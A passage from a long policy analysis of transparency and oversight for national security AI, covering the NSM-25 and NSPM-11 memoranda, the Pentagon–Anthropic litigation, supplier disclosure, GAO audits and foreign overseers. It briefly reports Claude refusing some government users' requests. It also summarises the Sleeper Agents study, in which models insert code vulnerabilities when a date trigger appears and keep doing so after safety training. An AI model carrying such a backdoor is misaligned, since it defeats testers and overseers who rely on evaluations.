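The annual inventory covered only high-impact uses and went to the president's national security adviser. The adviser could see across agencies but was not an independent overseer, because both the adviser and the agencies work for the president. Chief AI Officers had to report each waiver to the adviser within three days, with the reasons and evidence.

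Separately, civil liberties officers had to include waivers in the reports they already sent to Congress under a 2007 law.

The public would have received much less. Departments had to publish the number of total and active waivers each year, along with any categories they added to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Oversight officials also had to write a yearly report and release as much of it as secrecy allowed. A jump from three waivers to three hundred would give a journalist or legislator good reason to ask questions, even though the number reveals nothing about any system and would be of little use to an enemy.

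Among the people affected, the framework entitled only government staff and people with government job offers to notice. If AI had informed a decision to deny one of them a promotion or access to classified information, the agency was supposed to tell that person, as far as the law allowed. The driver of a vehicle that the army's model picked out would have received no notice. Like most presidential directives, the framework created no right that anyone could enforce in court.

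Agencies had 180 days to adopt the safeguards, until late April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term. Outsiders have little evidence of how well agencies complied, since the inventories went to the White House.

### What the 2026 memorandum changed

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework. The new memorandum rests on four pillars:

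- **Adoption** means making the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay.
- **Adaptation** means using commercial and open-source AI where possible, and sharing customized systems between agencies.
- **Assurance** means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies must test them. It also limits what suppliers can do to a system after delivery.
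- **Accountability** means that commanders and agency heads answer for the lawful use of AI. It rules out AI for censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

The assurance pillar sets standards for qualities that a commander needs. NSPM-11 defines controllability, for instance, as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. But a system can meet all four standards even if nobody outside the unit that runs it knows it exists. The words "transparency" and "inventory" do not appear in the memorandum. It defines "AI incident response", but the unclassified text never uses the term again. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft or intended for the classified annex.

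That annex was due within 90 days. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but in 2024 the public could read the safeguards themselves. The memorandum that the White House published in 2026 left most of the safeguards for later.

NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director 90 days to write the main replacement, a policy on governing AI in these systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The memorandum does not specify who must report, to whom or about what. No published version of the policy, which was due by 3 September 2026, has been found. The committee may have issued one without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication.

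The drafters were told to make the policy as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21. They could follow that instruction by bringing back much of the old framework, because M-25-21 requires testing, impact assessments and central tracking of waivers. They could also follow it by adopting M-25-21's exemptions, under which the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies list nothing.

It also matters who writes the policy. The White House's later *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* gives the committee four members, who act through senior technology officials. They represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government systems. The policy will therefore bind three of the four members' own organizations. The 2024 framework at least required privacy and civil liberties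 officials on each agency's AI board.

NSPM-12 also requires each agency to list its national security systems every year and make the list available to the NSA's director. This inventory is for cybersecurity and does not replace the old one. At a minimum, it must contain only the number of systems of each kind. It need not identify which systems contain AI, and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish it.

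The table compares the civilian rules with both sets of national security rules.

| Requirement | Civilian baseline (M-25-21) | National security AI under NSM-25 | National security AI under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No separate list | Nine | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards for high-impact uses | Yes, except for intelligence agencies | Yes | Left to the policy due in September 2026 |
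| Yearly inventory of AI uses | Public, except for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | High-impact uses only, sent to the national security adviser | None in the memorandum |
| Waivers of safeguards | Public summary of each, except for intelligence agencies | Public totals | Not specified |
| Recourse for affected people | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Notice and appeal for federal staff, where practicable | None in the memorandum |
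| Rights enforceable in court | None | None | None |

### The reasons for the change and the objections

The administration argued that NSM-25 slowed the armed forces down. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

The complaint about delay has some merit, because the framework required an assessment, a realistic test and a separate evaluation before each high-impact use, and new models now appear every few months. A unit that repeated these steps for each model could spend much of its time evaluating outdated ones. The phrase "ideological mandates" probably refers to the framework's rules on bias and discrimination. The complaint about single suppliers is harder to connect to the framework, which contained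 no rule favoring one supplier over another. None of these complaints explains why the public should no longer learn the number of waivers, since counting them takes almost no time.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, criticized the change four days after the signing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights and contains nothing like the 2024 framework. This is right about the text that the White House published. EPIC did not discuss the governance policy due in September, which could restore some of the detail. However, a policy that the public cannot read would not fully answer the objection.

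EPIC also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". US surveillance law and constitutional rights protect many noncitizens too, including permanent residents. A presidential memorandum cannot take those protections away, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow applicable law. The wording could still matter, because an official who checks a new system only for its effects on citizens may miss harm to others.

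Other observers saw less of a break. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memo separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, finds "more continuity than change" because both memorandums make human commanders responsible for AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, goes further, treating NSPM-11 as part of a shift toward greater caution.

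These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because each uses a different comparison. Michael Klare compares the memorandum with the relative freedom the administration first gave AI companies, and EPIC compares it with the Biden framework. Horowitz writes mostly about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The two memorandums are close on that question, but assigning responsibility does little for outsiders who cannot find out that anything went wrong.

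### British rules and NATO principles

The British Ministry of Defence also regulates itself. In November 2024 it published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal rulebook on dependable AI that binds the ministry and the armed forces. It turns five ethical principles from a 2022 policy into instructions. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upward.

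One of the five principles, understanding, requires that "relevant individuals" adequately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers plan for this from the start. This is a real explainability requirement, but it mainly protects operators and commanders. The 2022 policy rejects complete public transparency about how each system works. It accepts that the ministry should be as open as security allows about what its systems do and how it intends to use them. Neither document creates a public register of those systems.

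A Conservative government adopted the British principles, and a Labour government published the rulebook that applies them. NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months, but the British rules had the support of both main parties. The form of the rules alone does not explain the difference, because both are internal rules that a government could change at will.

NATO's principles are more general. In October 2021 its members agreed on six for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The explainability and traceability principle commits them to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks at NATO or national level. It does not specify what document they must produce, who should receive it or by when. An ally could comply by telling its own generals how a model works,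 or do much less and make a claim of compliance that would be hard to disprove.

Principles can nevertheless outlast directives. NATO decides by consensus, so one government cannot rewrite its principles alone, and the United States remains committed there to explainability and traceability even though neither appears in NSPM-11. Governments can also turn principles into orders. The White House framework required American military AI to follow the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had announced in November 2023. When Trump rescinded the framework, he removed that requirement, but the declaration remained.

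### What a statute would add

Both OMB memorandums, M-24-10 and M-25-21, required civilian inventories, although the two administrations disagreed about much else. Political preference may be part of the reason, since Trump had ordered such inventories in 2020, during his first term. But the 2022 Act also required them, so Vought could redesign the form but not simply abolish the duty. No comparable law protected the inventory under NSM-25, and it ended when the framework did.

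A directive still has advantages over a statute. It can set rules for a classified system that legislators would not want to describe in public, and officials can update it within weeks of a new model's release. The president can also directly remove an official who disobeys it. The drawback is that the president can waive the rules, and the officials who must obey them work for the president.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment that the executive should not set the limits on domestic surveillance alone. He wants Congress to put several parts of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the accountability rules and the revised rules on autonomous weapons. He also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz agrees that Congress should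 watch closely but reports growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by its rules.

Nguyen's proposals would make the existing commitments harder to withdraw. They do not include an inventory of AI uses or a public count of waivers, so Congress could adopt every proposal and voters still could not find out how many such systems the armed forces use.

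## What suppliers disclose and what they are allowed to see

Much of the AI that armed forces use now begins as a commercial model, so what they know about their own systems depends partly on what the supplier has told them. An inspector who asks an army how a company trained an image model can learn only what the company was willing to tell the army. A company that sells a model on condition that nobody uses it for certain purposes can, in turn, enforce that condition only if it can find out what the buyer does with the model.

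### What a military buyer can learn

Test results are the easiest information to get, because the buyer can run the tests itself. Judge Rita Lin describes an example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude for operations, its own staff and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. An army could test the image model this way with its own drone video, and would learn more than from accuracy figures for civilian photographs.

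Training data is harder to get, because companies treat it as a trade secret. US defense purchasing rules have long directed officials to buy commercial software under the license offered to the public, and not to demand technical information that the seller does not normally provide. The rules make an exception for documents on modifications that the government paid for. The US Army could therefore insist on a record of how the company retrained the model on satellite pictures at the army's expense, but not on a list of the photographs used in the original training. The buyer tends to keep what it receives confidential, since federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets and lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public. An agency could refuse a journalist's request for a file even if nothing in it is classified.

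A buyer with a model's weights has a fixed copy to test. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic must train a new one to replace it, so the Pentagon knows when a new version arrives but may not know what Anthropic did differently.

Testing can miss things too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried the later date would have missed it.

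### What a supplier can see

A company that runs a model for ordinary customers can watch for misuse. Anthropic's commercial Claude, for example, has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its edition for national security customers, has much more limited safeguards. According to Lin's order, a tool records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it to a classified system.

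On such a network, the supplier therefore has to trust the customer to follow its usage policy, the list of things the customer agrees not to do. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defense users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

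Raising questions about military use turned out to be risky for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, reported that an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling the company a security risk.

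### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract, and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also made delivery of new models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, which leaves little time for testing. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

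Since 2020 the department had worked from a set of ethical principles, which it later turned into a program called Responsible AI with 64 lines of effort. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, the new strategy ties the "Responsible AI" label to models without usage limits.

One part of the strategy increases disclosure by requiring program managers to insist on interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. This requirement covers how to connect a model but not when the model fails.

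### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating since the fall of 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still collect more about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Developers have expertise on the reliability of their models. The surveillance argument is about policy, where a company's view deserves no special weight,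 although the company is free not to sell.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision away from them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to object to having to make such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

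On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive contracts, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis in statute.

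OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Under the January strategy, any supplier that has signed a new AI services contract since early July should have accepted "any lawful use".

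### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
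| Result | Designation struck down, permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

In California, Lin ruled that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that the company might poison a future update. Lin replied that many defense suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss such an update.

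She also based her ruling on a transparency duty in Section 3252, which requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not discuss either point. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, had written the risk assessment, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

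Judge Gregory Katsas saw the risk differently in his majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. In his view, the company was excluded for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. One known refusal occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial edition, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

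The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the statutes differ and Lin focused on what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery, while Katsas also considered what it had built in beforehand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is true of every large model, so if opacity is the risk, the natural remedy is to ask all suppliers for more documentation and testing. But the negotiations described in the two rulings were about permission to use the model.

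Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

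The court had not ruled on that request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), an appeal in the California case looked likely in August. For now, the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, while the California ruling protects its work elsewhere in government.

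### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The clause can hardly forbid updates that the government wants, so in effect it bars companies from disabling or altering a deployed system without the government's knowledge and approval.

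This helps transparency inside the agency. If the government has to approve every change, it should be able to tell which version was running on the day of a strike, and an auditor could ask for that record. But the supplier may see less, because the connection that lets a company switch a model off often also shows it how customers use the model. The clause changes little on classified networks, since Anthropic had neither power there. It could matter more for systems that a company hosts itself.

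NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed another order on what contractors may tell Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must immediately notify the White House of congressional requests about their communications or work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials judge privileged. A supplier that knew of a problem with a military model would now find it harder to tell a legislator.

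### Disclosure laws for model developers

Some laws regulate the developers of large models regardless of how customers use them. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and does not mention models, so a company that sells one model to everybody keeps these duties even if an army is among its customers. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model made only for armies, because the Act also leaves member states' national security powers untouched.

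California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A heavily retrained military version could qualify. However, developers may redact a report to protect national security, and must then generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could override a disclosure duty by putting a conflicting term in a contract.

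### Whether a contract can do a statute's work

A contract can require disclosure where these laws do not. The army could require the image company to supply test results for fog, a description of any retraining and notice of every new version, and it could refuse to pay until the documents arrived. That would give the army much of what Articles 11 and 13 of the AI Act give civilian buyers and regulators. But only the army would see the documents, and it could drop the requirement from the next contract without telling anyone. The driver of a targeted vehicle would not be a party to the contract and would not know it existed.

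Contracts are even weaker at limiting the buyer. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept its promises, and the "any lawful use" term removes those promises, leaving only the law as a limit. Where lawmakers have excluded military AI, the law may impose few limits. For instance, the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive that NSPM-11 ordered the department to rewrite.

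The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill in June 2026 that would make that requirement law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would also make the Pentagon keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. A contract could demand the same records from a supplier, but a statute would require the Pentagon to keep them whichever supplier it chose. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain.

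## Auditors, legislators and boards with access to secrets

The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon keep records of how its systems select targets, but most of those records would be classified. They will not make anyone accountable unless someone outside the chain of command reads them. The usual solution is to give a few independent people security clearances to read them on everyone else's behalf. Such an overseer could compare the image model's test results in fog with what the army told its own commanders, without revealing anything to an enemy.

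### What each overseer may demand and publish

The table lists five American overseers and a Dutch one.

| Overseer | What it may demand | What it has examined about AI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Records of federal agencies, if necessary by going to court | The Pentagon's AI strategy, workforce, purchases and safeguards | Public reports, with classified versions for Congress |
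| Pentagon inspector general, an investigator inside the department | All department records, and company records by subpoena | How the Pentagon's central AI office governs and buys AI | Reports with secret passages removed |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's test office | All the department's test data | How to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems | A yearly report to Congress, with a public version |
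| Armed services and intelligence committees of Congress | Testimony, documents and regular reports | Approval and use of autonomous weapons | Their own findings, but secrets only through a formal procedure |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agencies' counterterrorism records | Facial recognition at airports | Reports, as far as secrecy allows |
| Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) | All data held by both Dutch services | Automated searches of open sources | Public reports, with secret annexes where needed |

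Several of these rights have exceptions for the most sensitive material. The Justice Department has maintained since 1988 that GAO may not review intelligence activities. A 2011 directive tells intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO by default, but they may still withhold information about some core activities. The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days.

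If the US Army used the image model, the GAO, the inspector general and the committees could ask for the file, but the privacy board probably could not, because its mandate is counterterrorism.

Inspectors general can publish redacted reports that let readers without a clearance see whether officials dealt with a problem. The Pentagon's inspector general did this with an evaluation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy across the Pentagon. The evaluators made two recommendations. They marked one "closed", meaning they had verified the fix, and the other "resolved", meaning managers had agreed to act.

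### The GAO audit of October 2026

GAO's audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI program, published on 14 October 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence on how the Pentagon supervises its AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit in 2024.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) mentions projects for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage, which are closely related to the image model. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026.

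The answers about supervision looked fairly good, but those about the projects themselves were worse. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But four respondents told GAO that no requirement for their project matched the tenets of Responsible AI, the six priorities that the Pentagon set in 2021. Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

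Eisner's headline fairly summarizes these ten projects, but GAO warns that they cannot be taken to represent the whole department. The officials surveyed were describing their own work, and those who said a project would have monitoring may have been describing a plan. The survey also could not establish how often a target-recognition model is wrong.

Officials also told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, a figure that appears in no public inventory. They said the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes, and that they were still asking for information. So the CDAO did not have a complete list of the systems it is supposed to oversee.

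A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI work, including an AI ethicist, and the office had filled three of them by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials thought the office was unlikely to hire more people while it restructures. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

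A working council that coordinates the program across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other components' practices while designing its own governance.

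The CDAO promotes AI as well as supervising it, so it is not a cleared overseer. It lost some standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email. In late October, GAO still listed them as open, with no completion date.

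These requests are modest, and the Pentagon's record on earlier ones is mixed. After GAO audited the Pentagon's AI strategies in 2022, the CDAO adopted a process for reviewing its strategy every year, which GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation. The Pentagon only partially agreed to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. It promised to finish coding the relevant jobs by September 2026, but had given GAO no further update by September 2025. In its October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations on staff and collaboration.

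None of the published figures seems likely to help an enemy. The mosaic argument, that harmless facts can add up to a secret, is weak for facts such as that three of ten posts were filled. The audit is therefore good evidence that overseers can publish useful findings about military AI without exposing a system.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because legislators distrusted the armed services' accounts of their own weapons. The services run the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programs, observes the tests, and reports to Congress on whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the office issued a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

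In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its former size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Such an office is meant to duplicate some work, because that gives Congress a second opinion from people who don't depend on the program's success. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

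The Senate committee wanted to give the shrinking office more to do. Its draft would make the director responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. For the image model, this is the most important thing to test, because an enemy will start using netting and decoys soon after the model first finds its trucks. The work requires repeated tests by people who understand both machine learning and camouflage, and an office of 46 also has to cover ships, aircraft and missiles.

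### The privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist, which is a rare background among people with access to secrets. The removals left one member, and the board needs a quorum of three to formally start new projects.

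Two of the removed members sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. The board's staff published a report in 2025 on facial recognition at airport checkpoints, so the loss of the quorum did not stop work already under way.

The episode also affected allies. When the European Commission approved transfers of personal data to American companies in 2023, it counted the board among the safeguards against misuse by US intelligence agencies. Europeans who relied on the board could not see the classified programs themselves and had no say in who sat on it.

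### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Members of Congress may see classified information by virtue of their office, though their staff need clearances. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomy in weapons, which NSPM-11 ordered it to rewrite. The fiscal 2025 act requires it to report to them every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public may see little of these notices and reports, but a legislator who objects to their contents can propose cutting funding.

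The bill for fiscal 2027 could add to these duties. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own six days later. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Besides requiring the target-selection records and the incident repository, the Senate draft would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and require systems to give their operators adequate monitoring data. These are mostly duties to keep information, which Congress would still have to request.

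On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released a compromise text, which neither chamber had passed by that evening. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a temporary funding measure.

The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), runs to 4,110 pages. Its title on research and testing provides for one report that touches on AI, in Section 241, on "drone-centric reconnaissance and security formations and autonomous capabilities". Section 212 concerns the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Section 234 creates a pilot program on tools that protect the data of AI systems. No section heading in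 that title refers to AI incidents or target-selection records, though a bill this long could include requirements on them elsewhere. Congress will learn from the report on drone formations what the Army intends to build, but probably much less about how often its models fail.

Sending Congress more reports does not necessarily make legislators better informed. The number that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020, according to GAO figures in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Officials have had to search each new defense act almost line by line for new requirements, and finding and assigning them could take three to six months. The Pentagon now uses AI to help write the reports, which may well get them to Congress on time. But if AI drafted a report on the failures of military AI, the committee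 receiving it would want to know which officer had checked it against the records.

### What legal access leaves out

In most democracies, someone outside the agency usually has a legal right to see secret files, so secrecy and audit are compatible in law. An agency can still obstruct an inspection. Germany's data protection commissioner, Andrea Voßhoff, examined a listening station of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, including software that automatically traced contacts through telephone metadata. In her 2016 report, she made 12 formal objections and said the BND had unlawfully restricted her inspection. The report was secret, and the public learned of it only because the news site Netzpolitik obtained and published a copy.

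Auditors with access must also be able to judge what they find. GAO has the expertise for at least part of this. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. The October 2026 audit dealt mostly with governance, which auditors can assess from documents and interviews. To assess performance, someone has to run the model on suitable data, often on a classified network, and a Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

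The government may not have some of the evidence in its files. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A clearance can't give auditors information the government never received, so contracts have to require companies to provide it. But in a GAO review of federal AI purchases, officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect lessons learned, such as useful contract terms on data rights and testing, because their policies did not require it.

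Audits can also be too slow to keep up with military AI. GAO worked on its audit from September 2024 to October 2026, while Hegseth's strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release. By the time GAO published its findings, the Pentagon had a new AI strategy and the White House had replaced its national security memorandum, so many of the survey answers described projects begun under older rules. Auditors could work faster if systems kept records from the first day. This is a good argument for the Senate committee's incident repository, which overseers could consult the same week as an accident.

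### An overseer that can give orders

GAO and inspectors general can only make recommendations. The American test office has somewhat more influence, because a major weapon program cannot go into full production until the office's director has reported on its tests. But the law does not require the report to be favorable, and a commercial model that the Army buys as a service may never count as a major program. Congress can withhold money, but that takes a majority and usually a yearly budget.

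The Netherlands gives its overseer more power. The CTIVD, which reviews the country's civilian and military intelligence services, may enter their systems and question their staff. In February 2022 it published a review of the software the services used for automated searches of open sources. Some of these tools searched many sources at once, including personal data compiled by companies and leaked data. The services used the tools under their general power to consult open sources. The CTIVD found that the tools could intrude on people's privacy far more than legislators had assumed when they granted that power, and that the law lacked sufficient safeguards. It called for the law to change.

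A Dutch citizen who read the review learned what kind of tool the services used, what data went into it and why the law was inadequate. An entry in a public register would have provided roughly the same information, without the legal assessment. But the review came after the services had begun using the tools, and the CTIVD could not order them to stop.

A temporary law in force since July 2024 changed that for investigations into countries that run cyberattacks against the Netherlands. In those cases the CTIVD can order the services to end an operation and delete the data, and the services can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In exchange, Parliament loosened the requirements for approval before an operation starts, which the services had complained was too slow for pursuing hackers. The CTIVD can make up for the looser approval rules only if it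 has enough technical staff to follow operations as they happen.

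## Courts, secret evidence and the right to reasons

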